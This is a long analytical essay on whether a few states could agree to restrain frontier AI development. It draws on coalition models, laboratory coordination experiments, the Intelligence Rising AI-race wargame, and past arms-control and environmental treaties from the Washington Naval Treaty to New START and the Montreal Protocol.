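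Nordhaus leaves payments between members out of his model because arguments over them could break up a coalition. If an agreement among three regions creates a gain of 300 and any two can decide how to share it, they might start with 100 each. Two regions could then vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third could offer one of them a better deal, and so on without end. Nordhaus prefers to negotiate over one number that applies to everyone, such as a carbon price. A common compute threshold would have the same advantage, whereas separate chip quotas for each country would invite this kind of dispute.

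In Nordhaus's model, differences in country size do little to raise carbon prices when there is no agreement. A large country sets a higher price because it gets more of the benefit of its own efforts, so one with a fifth of the world's output sets its price at a fifth of the efficient level. But most countries are small. Ten equal countries would reach 10% of the efficient level, and countries as unequal as real ones would reach only about 12%.

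### When one outsider is enough

In all these models, restraint by some states does some good even if others race. In a weakest-link problem, restraint does good only if every state restrains itself. Suppose each state does so with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all the other states restrain themselves is then 0.9 for a state in a group of two, 0.66 in a group of five and 0.39 in a group of ten. To be 90% sure of nine others, a state would have to be almost 99% sure of each.

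In this situation, a coalition of three out of ten states achieves nothing. But no state can free-ride, so an agreement among all ten is stable if they agree on the danger and trust one another enough. A clause requiring all ten signatures is also credible, because nine states have no reason to go ahead without the tenth.

The same fact gives the last state a lot of bargaining power. If each state values restraint by all at 5 and racing by all at 1, each of the first nine would give up almost 4 to get the tenth to sign. The tenth could demand nearly 36 in total, even if it wanted the treaty as much as the others did.

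New AI powers threaten an existing agreement much more when the problem is a weakest-link one. Two states lose their reason to restrain themselves as soon as a third starts to race, whereas three members of Barrett's coalition can carry on while seven other states do as they like.

### Starting with a few members

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups provide shared benefits more easily, partly because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. Kenneth Oye also argued, in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), that in larger groups of states, common interests are harder to identify, defection is more likely, and defectors are harder to punish.

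These arguments don't establish how small a group has to be. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) proves a version of Olson's claim, that only a small number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. But that number depends on the problem, and the limit is below three countries for some problems and at least 200 for others.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), argue that a small start also leads to a stricter treaty. Gilligan illustrates their reasoning with eleven states ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. The members vote on a single limit for all, and the median member's preference wins. That is the sixth state's preference if all eleven join, but the third state's much stricter preference if only the five most willing join. The five can then admit other states as they become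 willing to accept a strict limit.

Gilligan objects that the conclusion depends on giving every member the same limit. His model lets the limits differ. Without a treaty, four of its five states would each emit one unit of pollution, and the fifth, which is less willing to cut, would emit two. One of the four drafts the treaty.

| | Treaty with all five states | Treaty without the fifth |
|---|---|---|
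| State that drafts the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three other willing states | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth state | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total pollution | 2.18 | 3.47 |

When the treaty includes the reluctant state, the three willing states make deeper cuts. They benefit from its reduction, so the drafter can ask more of them and they will still sign.

The fifth state, however, would be better off outside the treaty. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that nothing takes effect until every invited state has accepted, a limitation he acknowledges. His broad treaty therefore has the same weakness as a treaty that needs ten signatures, because the willing states may go ahead without the last one.

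Gilligan's examples fit his explanation fairly well. The founders of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, invited states widely and admitted India, one of the most protectionist countries in the world, because each member could keep its own tariffs. A monetary union has a single money supply, and the Europeans planning one discussed starting with a "hard core" of countries. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) also think a simple trade-off is probably misleading, because an agreement can be deep in some respects and shallow in others.

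The trade-off may also depend on timing. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it affects the first trade agreement a large group makes when its members want different things, but expect it to disappear in follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that a coalition can start small and grow large if its members cooperate only partially. In that model, narrow agreements are deep and long-lasting, while broad ones are shallow and short-lived.

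An AI agreement could vary some of its rules between members. A state with few chips might report less often than one with many, or have more time to comply. A ban on training above a compute threshold is harder to vary. If a single system above the limit could cause a catastrophe, allowing one reluctant state a higher limit would defeat the ban's purpose. The other members would have to offer that state something else, such as money or access to their models.

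Admitting states one at a time also works only if those still outside can't do too much damage in the meantime. If a state joins a climate agreement a few years late, its extra emissions add to the total but don't undo what the members have achieved. With AI, the founders can safely wait for a reluctant state only while it is still unable to build the system they fear, and that period shortens as training gets cheaper.

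## Experiments on group size and simulated AI crises

Models of races and coalitions assume that governments work out their best move. Economists have had volunteers play similar games for real money in groups of different sizes. Other researchers have asked people with some knowledge of AI to role-play a race between the United States and China. These exercises show what people do when the theory allows several outcomes, although no real government had anything at stake.

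### When the lowest choice counts

The minimum-effort game is a laboratory version of the weakest-link problem. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, were the first to test it. Each player privately picks a whole number from 1 to 7, and the lowest number in the group affects everyone's pay. In a later experiment, Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, paid each player, in dollars,

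0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each player earns 90 cents if everyone picks 7 and 30 cents if everyone picks 1. Someone who picks 7 while another player picks 1 loses 30 cents. The game is a stag hunt with seven levels of effort, so the main reason to pick a low number is fear that somebody else will.

Among pairs who kept the same partner, 12 of 14 reached 7. In all seven groups of 14 to 16 players, the lowest number was 1 in every round after the third. Weber combines these results with those of later experiments, as of the fifth round:

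| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Much of the damage comes with the third player, partly because each player has to trust all the others at once. If players could pick only 1 or 7, a player with one partner would need to be just over 50% sure that the partner would pick 7 to justify picking it too. With two others, the player would need to be 71% sure of each, and with 14 others, 95% sure.

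Groups that had fallen to 1 didn't recover. If states behave the same way, an AI race will be harder to stop than to prevent.

These players couldn't talk to one another, but governments can. According to Weber, communication helps small groups, but large ones still struggle to coordinate. A few experimenters have got better results from groups of seven or eight by changing the payoffs, and an agreement could try to do the same with penalties and rewards.

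### Adding players one at a time

Many large organisations coordinate well, and most of them began small. Weber tested whether starting small explains their success. Five groups of 12 students started at full size, and in all five the lowest number fell to 1. In nine other sessions, two players began and the rest joined later, almost always one at a time, on a schedule everyone knew. Newcomers could see the lowest number from every earlier round.

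Three of these nine groups still had a lowest number of 7 when they reached 12 members. Of the rest, one held at 5 and another at 3 for most of their time at full size, and four sank to 1. No group that started with 12 members ever reached 7. If each session counts as one observation, the difference between groups that grew to 12 members and those that started with 12 is only weakly significant, with a p-value of about 0.1.

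In three further sessions, the newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about earlier rounds. In each group, the lowest number had dropped below 7 by the time the group had four members, and to 1 by the time it had eight. Slow growth therefore helped only when newcomers knew the group's record.

Growth was still the riskiest time. Across the twelve growing groups, the lowest number fell 34 times, and 24 of those falls came in a round when somebody joined. One group came to expect a fall of 1 with each new member, and some players began lowering their choices in advance. In a related experiment, Weber let four players act as managers and decide how fast their groups should grow. All four went too fast at first. Two started again, grew more slowly, and ended with groups of 12 whose lowest numbers were 6 and 7.

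For an AI agreement, these results favour admitting states gradually and showing each one a reliable record of who has complied. But a treaty's founders would have much less control over the timing than Weber did. His newcomers collected a fixed payment until their turn came, whereas a state outside an AI agreement can race while it waits. Several states might also gain the capability in the same year, and founders who expand too quickly may not be able to try again.

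Groups can also grow without a schedule. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2017), players could leave their groups or merge them, and larger groups offered greater rewards. Large, well-coordinated groups came to dominate in most of the communities. They grew from small groups whose members made the maximum effort and didn't overreact to an occasional dip. Players in the laboratory could protect themselves by leaving a careless group, but a state can't escape a worldwide AI disaster by leaving a treaty.

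### Two sellers and four

In the minimum-effort game, nobody gains by letting the others down. Economists also study markets where firms can profit by cheating. In a Cournot market, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms earn the most together if they all hold back, but each could earn more by producing extra while the others hold back. Collusion harms customers, but it poses the same problem for firms as mutual restraint does for rival states.

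Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran such markets with two to five firms and reviewed earlier experiments. They found some collusion in markets with two firms. Markets with three firms tended to produce about as much as theory predicts when each firm acts in its own interest. Markets with four or five firms never became collusive and often produced more than the theory predicts.

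A simple example shows that incentives alone may not explain the difference. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output, and production costs nothing.

| Profit per firm and round | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| All hold back | 18 | 9 |
| Each looks after itself | 16 | 5.76 |
| One cheats while the rest hold back | 20.25 | 14.06 |
| Discount factor needed for cooperation | 0.53 | 0.61 |

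Four firms gain 56% by cooperating, while two gain 12.5%. Four need to value the future only a little more than two do for the threat of permanent competition to keep them cooperating. Yet the experiments suggest that two firms can sometimes cooperate and four can't, perhaps because a firm with three rivals can't easily tell which one has cheated or punish only that one.

More time helps two firms collude, but apparently not four. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds. Pairs slowly became more collusive, but no group of four did so permanently, and average output in those groups stayed above the level predicted for firms acting alone.

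The evidence on three firms is less consistent. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* cites Waichman and colleagues (2014), who found more collusion between two firms than among three when the players couldn't communicate, but the difference was not statistically significant in their sample of managers.

Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) studied voluntary contributions to a shared fund and found that larger groups do not always contribute less, even when members gain by free-riding. This result is easier to reconcile with the repeated game in which each state's restraint gives everyone the same benefit, however many states there are. The Cournot markets are closer to a contest over a prize that the players have to divide.

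### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Groups of ten can cooperate well if they know exactly how much they must contribute to avoid a loss. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Germany play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and give them to the group. Each chip given paid every member €0.05. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group total and made non-binding pledges of their own contributions.

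Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold of 150 chips. In each of the other two, one person gave far less than promised. All ten groups succeeded in a second version, where the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, groups gave only 77 chips on average, so most were certain to suffer the loss. These groups also proposed more than the groups with a known threshold, but 82% of players gave less than they pledged.

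Uncertainty about the threshold turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma because it lowers the value of one more chip to its buyer. When a group is one chip short of a known threshold, the last chip saves its buyer €15. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range cuts the risk by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 payment, while an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group.

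By the same arithmetic, buying the last expensive chip pays only if the uncertain range is less than about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested narrower ranges, and the results fit:

| Where the threshold could lie | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | 40% |
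| 140 to 160 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | 0% |

Nobody knows how much compute, or which capability, would make an AI system catastrophic. A treaty can set a limit, but a government that believes the danger starts much higher has little reason to respect it. Disagreement about how bad a catastrophe would be may matter less, since groups in the experiments did well even when the size of the loss was uncertain. But they knew that the loss would be at least €10, whereas some governments may doubt that there is any catastrophe to avoid.

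Restraint might be easier to achieve with AI than in this game. A single chip in the game hardly changes the risk, and most of its benefit goes to other players, but one frontier training run might cross a large part of the uncertain range at once. If a government believed this, it would have a stronger reason for restraint than any student had, because it would bear much of the added risk itself.

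In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Groups that missed a threshold lost 90% of their remaining money. In one version the threshold was $120, and in the others players knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that didn't know the exact threshold received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

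| Information | Groups that gave at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Threshold known from the start | 90% |
| Threshold uncertain throughout | 30% |
| Warning that it lay between $84 and $156 | 40% |
| Warning that it lay between $108 and $132 | 70% |

The precise warning raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the rise from 30% to 70% was not statistically significant with ten groups in each version. Only two of the ten groups that received it gave the $132 ($22 a person) needed to be completely safe. An AI accident that frightened governments but left them unsure how close they were to something worse would be more like the vague warning, which did little. Hurlstone and colleagues note that an uncertain threshold brings more cooperation than no threshold, so naming a danger still seems better than ignoring it.

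### Forty-three games of an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about the race to what its designers call radically transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024 in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Usually two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years. In a turn, each team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, and it can keep these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, often by rolling dice.

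Most games had 8 to 12 players. The hosts included AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses, and at least 39 games included someone who worked on AI or was training to. These players knew far more about the subject than the students in the laboratory games, and many were already worried about AI risk.

Even so, they rarely agreed to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that defections were common in "the few games" with such an agreement. After a treaty, the facilitator could ask each team in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated. In talks near the end of a game, under time pressure, the teams mostly failed to find terms that suited both governments. A change of president from Democrat to Republican often undid earlier commitments.

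Fear of what a winner would do was another obstacle. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The facilitators came to think that an agreement must guarantee each state's autonomy after somebody succeeds, but saw no easy way to make that guarantee believable. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and agreed on strict verification. Pausing before the most advanced stage also tended to help. But no team ready to deploy its system held back over immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

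The facilitators tried adding other teams in early versions. Teams with no advanced AI research and no direct authority over it could do little and hardly changed the outcome. This supports concentrating on a few states for now, but it doesn't show what happens when a new state gains the capability, because none of the added teams gained it.

The game's design probably made cooperation look harder than it is in some respects. Asking every team whether it wanted to cheat suggested the idea. Players also knew the game would end soon, so cheating near the end could not hurt their future dealings, and several of Weber's groups also did worse in their last rounds. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. In other respects, the game may have made cooperation look easier than it is, since it rewarded players who wanted to explore solutions, and they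 faced no real consequences if their country lost.

The evidence about how states behave is also thin. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, compared notes and then wrote up their impressions with a fourth author. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The players came mainly from Europe and the United States, so the paper's description of China as more consistent than America and at least as careful about safety reflects how these players imagine the Chinese government.

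### From players to governments

The percentages in the laboratory tables shouldn't be read as forecasts of how governments would behave. Unlike a student risking a few euros, a government has advisers, spies and domestic opponents, and it can draft a treaty instead of guessing what a stranger will do. Two hostile governments might do worse than a pair of students, while six allies with good inspectors might do much better than six strangers. But each additional player is one more who might falter. Higher stakes don't remove that problem, and they may make it worse if misplaced trust could endanger a state's security.

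Promises tend to fail when cheating is easy to hide and nobody knows where the danger starts. This finding is the least affected by either objection. The students broke non-binding pledges without a facilitator influencing the story. The *Intelligence Rising* players knew far more about AI and did much the same, even though a dice roll would decide whether their systems were safe. Neither case rules out a working agreement with real inspections, which the students never had and the wargame teams seldom achieved.

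The evidence that extra members make cooperation harder is narrower, because it comes only from laboratory experiments. The wargame *Intelligence Rising* usually had four teams, and the extra teams in early versions hardly mattered. A more useful wargame would let the American and Chinese teams sign an agreement and then, halfway through the game, give a third state the ability to build frontier AI.

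## Past treaties that began with a few states

In some real treaties, a few states agreed on limits, and later another state gained the means to undermine them or one of the founders outgrew its share. The *Intelligence Rising* games did not cover this situation. The table compares seven such agreements.

| Agreement | Founders | Length of talks | What it limited | How members checked | How others came in | Effect of new technology | Outcome |
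|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 5 | 3 months | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Spies, press reports | No accession; separate British deal with Germany in 1935 | Building moved to cruisers and submarines | Ended in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | 3 | Almost 5 years | Nuclear tests in the air, under water and in space | Each state's own sensors | Open to all; France and China refused | Testing moved underground | In force |
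| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 2 superpowers behind the main draft | About 3 years | Spread of nuclear weapons | International inspectors at civilian sites | Civilian technology, protection, pressure | Centrifuges made enrichment easier to hide | In force, with four nuclear-armed states outside |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty (1972) | 2 | 2.5 years | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites | No accession | Several warheads on each missile | Later treaties replaced SALT; US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
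| Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) | 7 | About 4 years | Exports of missiles and parts | Shared intelligence | By invitation; now 35 members | Drones blurred the categories | Operating, but not legally binding |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | 24 and the European Community | 9 months | Chemicals that destroy ozone | National reports, air measurements | Trade bans, a fund, extra time | Substitutes made compliance cheaper | In force, with practically every state |
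| New START (2010) | 2 | About 1 year | Deployed long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites, data exchange, inspections | No accession | New Russian weapons outside the limits | Expired in February 2026 |

Having fewer founders didn't make talks faster. Five naval powers finished in three months, while three nuclear powers negotiated a test ban for almost five years. These figures cover only formal talks, which often follow years of preparation, but even the formal talks are long by the standards of AI. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 16-fold during talks as long as those for SALT I, and almost 190-fold during talks as long as those for the test ban. A compute threshold proposed at the start of such talks might therefore be useless by the time they end.

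### Five navies

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning fleets of expensive new battleships. At a conference in Washington, they agreed with France and Italy to stop. The treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, none of the five countries was to start a new battleship for ten years.

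Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic cables and knew it would give way. In return for Japan's concession, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, so the Japanese navy would remain the strongest in its own waters. A state may accept a smaller share if the other terms protect it.

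The treaty had no inspections and little need for them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and that the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Spies couldn't detect whether a ship was slightly over the weight limit, but an excess that small made little difference.

Navies instead competed in ships that the treaty didn't limit, especially cruisers. In 1927, the United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva to limit those too. The talks failed because the Americans and British couldn't agree on numbers and sizes, even though five states had managed to agree on the earlier treaty. The three reached a deal on cruisers in London in 1930, but France and Italy stayed out of that part.

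Japan's military leaders increasingly resented the 60% share. Their government demanded equality and, when the others refused, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. It failed because one founder would no longer accept an inferior position, not because a new naval power had emerged.

It would be even harder to persuade China to accept fixed ratios. Japan abandoned the naval treaty that limited it to three-fifths of American capital-ship tonnage, and a treaty that froze the shares of AI computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 list would limit China to a fifth of the American total.

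### Inspections that reveal too much

The same powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but agreed on none. Coe and Vaynman think the reason was inspection. Spies couldn't tell who was complying, because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could tell, as they had in defeated Germany, where even the French admitted that the system had worked.

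Britain refused to let inspectors in because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against Germany, and ministers feared that the French would stop believing the promise if they learned of the shortage. In an agreement with more members, more states could learn of such a weakness, including some that a state wants to reassure and some that it wants to deter.

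Coe and Vaynman turn this into a model. A state can try to arm in secret at a cost k, and the attempt succeeds in any one period with probability λ. Its rival sees a success at once, but detects a failed attempt only with probability τ. G is what the state would gain by arming successfully instead of being caught, S is the most it can be paid for complying, and δ is the discount factor. The state keeps its promise if

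δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the state's expected loss when the rival finds out, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating. With δ = 0.9, S = 2, G = 5 and k = 0.1, the rival must be able to detect at least 31% of failed attempts if a secret attempt has a 20% chance of success in each period, and 91% if the chance is 40%. A state that can arm faster therefore has to accept closer inspection.

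Inspection also has an upper limit, because a state won't admit inspectors who would learn so much that their government would rather attack or start an arms race than keep the deal. If any system able to detect more than 60% of attempts to cheat reveals too much, the first deal in the example is possible and the second isn't. Without this limit, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because both sides could open everything to inspection.

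Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to show how badly this can go wrong. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, who wanted access to his palaces and to the agency that had hidden the programmes and also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as proof that he had something to hide, and their mistake contributed to the 2003 war.

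Better design can sometimes let inspectors verify a treaty without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on medium-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. The 1987 treaty allowed far narrower inspections. At a missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles.

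States have also left out of treaties what they couldn't verify. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground nuclear tests because only on-site inspectors could then reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake, and the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how many inspections to permit. They banned only the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. By this reasoning, states could more easily agree to limit large data centres than to limit what the chips inside them compute, because the data centres are easier to detect from outside.

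According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races they study account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but doesn't mean inspection explains 40% of failed negotiations. Coe and Vaynman also judged from documents how severe each government thought the risk was, when they already knew which talks had succeeded. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block a treaty only because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous to accept. Their evidence is strongest where the same two governments negotiated twice and only the means of checking compliance had changed much.

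### Two arsenals, then three

In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles but reached no agreement. A few years later, both had satellites good enough to count missile silos, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) succeeded. The agreements of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles. Both governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

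Satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. Both sides fitted missiles with several warheads, so their arsenals became more destructive while the number of launchers stayed within the limit. Gains in algorithmic efficiency weaken a compute threshold in the same way.

The treaties also served purposes other than safety. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that the Nixon administration wanted the ABM Treaty to reduce arms, stabilise the balance and give the United States an advantage. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, and that both feared these challenges could lead to war between them. If so, the rise of other states gave them a reason to cooperate. The United States and China might have a similar motive for an AI agreement, and states outside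 it would probably notice.

States outside the ABM Treaty later helped to end it. When the United States withdrew in 2002, it said it needed defences against terrorists and smaller hostile states. Limits on offensive weapons lasted longer. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), its expiry left the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in more than half a century.

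Vladimir Putin had offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump ignored the offer and said he wanted a treaty that included China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to over 600 since 2020. China refused. Russia says that a better deal would have to take account of the British and French arsenals, according to Fakti.bg's *Reuters: US discusses nuclear arms treaty with Russia in Geneva* (2026). These demands could expand the negotiations from two states to five.

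Even three create a problem that two don't have. Two states that want equality can both have it. But suppose the United States wants as many warheads as Russia and China combined, while Russia wants as many as the United States and China combined. If A, R and C are the sizes of the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals, they are asking for

A ≥ R + C and R ≥ A + C.

Adding the two inequalities gives C ≤ 0, so both can be satisfied only if China has no warheads. Otherwise, at least one state has to accept being outnumbered by the other two combined, as Britain did in 1922 when it gave up its old goal of matching the next two largest navies together.

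The United States and Russia were already failing to keep New START working, but China's build-up mainly made the treaty harder to replace. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the treaty also left out short-range nuclear weapons and some of the new weapons Putin had announced.

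American officials met the Russians in Geneva in February 2026, planned to meet the Chinese the next day, and also held talks with Britain and France. In November, Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) reported that China was still resisting a three-way treaty, partly because its arsenal was smaller. The latest, less ambitious plan is for the three countries to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to the title of the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

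### A cartel and a bargain

By the end of 1964, five states had tested nuclear weapons, and many people expected dozens more to follow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognised those five as nuclear-weapon states. The other states that joined agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their civilian nuclear sites. In return, they got help with nuclear energy and a promise of negotiations on disarmament.

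After several false starts, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the main text of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty between themselves while taking part in wider talks. As the Carnegie Endowment (2010) explains, both wanted to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons, and each protected many states that could go without them if they trusted that protection.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine two common views of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a bargain that most states found worthwhile and as a cartel through which the superpowers kept other states weak. In their theory, it had to be both. The superpowers had to cooperate to coerce the few states that still wanted the bomb, because a superpower acting alone would have borne the whole burden and left its rival free to take advantage of the dispute. But they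 could coerce only a few states, so most had to comply willingly. Coe and Vaynman find support for the theory in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that refused to join or broke the rules, and they conclude that the treaty substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

Coe and Vaynman believe the superpowers began to cooperate because France and China had become difficult allies once they had their own nuclear weapons. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti thinks the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States mattered more, along with Soviet fear of a West German bomb. On his account, agreement became possible because the rivals had become equally vulnerable, which a count of nuclear states wouldn't show. In the same forum, Julia Macdonald asks whether a theory about two superpowers would still hold if China became a third,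 and whether China would want to cooperate as the Soviet Union did.

Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that two enforcers were less effective than one, because states that rejected the treaty during the Cold War could play the superpowers off against each other. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States could press those states much harder. This gives some support to the idea that control is easier with fewer leading states, though the enforcer's power changed as well as the number of enforcers. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) expect American policy to become less effective as the balance of power shifts, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that a three-way arms race would weaken the whole system.

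So far, fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than most people expected. Stafford and Trager (2022) write in a draft paper, *The IAEA Solution*, that about 40 countries could build them but only nine have. They partly credit shared civilian technology. In their model, a leader who pays a rival to stay out of a race has no reason to keep paying once the rival is too far behind to return. A rival that receives technology stays close enough to race again, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. When both the final prize and the gains along the way are large, the leader will make a deal only if the rival also starts out fairly close. Civilian help sometimes did spread the know-how for weapons, as critics worry.

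India used a Canadian reactor, supplied for peaceful purposes, to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. Seven supplier states, including the Soviet Union, responded by founding the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on rules for nuclear exports and now has 48 members. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left in 2003.

The holdouts didn't always face severe consequences. The United States tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons and, when that failed, pressed them at least not to test or display the weapons. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, the secretary of defence, said that it still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". States enforcing an AI agreement would also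 have allies they didn't want to lose.

**Centrifuges.** Early American plants for enriching uranium were enormous, forced gas through thousands of barriers, and used as much electricity as a city. Centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed, need roughly a fiftieth of the electricity for the same work and can fit in a much smaller building. They made enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, and more efficient algorithms could do the same for AI training.

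In 1975, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Pakistan then bought components from European firms, often parts that the export rules didn't yet cover. Khan's network later sold equipment and designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea, using a workshop in Malaysia and traders in Dubai. The supplier states kept adding parts to their control lists, but the network could buy from factories in countries with weaker controls. It collapsed only after a shipment to Libya was intercepted in 2003.

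The centrifuge weakened nuclear controls but didn't end them. Half a century after Khan's theft, few of the states that could build enrichment plants have built bombs. An AI agreement would likewise have to restrain fewer states than could afford a frontier training run, if the rest could be persuaded that they were better off without one. But suppliers had decades to adapt to the centrifuge. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to reach a given AI capability will fall 50-fold in about three and a half years.

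The success of the Missile Technology Control Regime depended heavily on suppliers outside it. In 1987, seven rich democracies agreed to restrict exports of missiles that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The restrictions slowed several missile programmes, but North Korea, which wasn't a member, sold missiles to Iran, Pakistan and others.

### A treaty that grew easier to join

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. A few companies in rich countries made most of these chemicals, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter. The treaty took effect once at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. An AI treaty with a membership threshold based on computing power would work similarly.

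Members of the Montreal Protocol had to stop trading in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties, and later in products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Each new member raised the cost of staying out, as in Nordhaus's climate club. Poorer countries with low consumption got ten extra years to comply. That wasn't enough for China and India, which planned to put refrigerators in hundreds of millions of homes. In 1990, the members created a fund to help poorer countries comply, with $160 million for its first three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009, every UN member state had joined.

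The protocol also became stricter as it gained members. It began with a 50% cut in the main CFCs, and its members later agreed to phase them out. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommend a similar path for treaties in general, although Montreal's early members didn't have to keep reluctant states out to get a strict rule.

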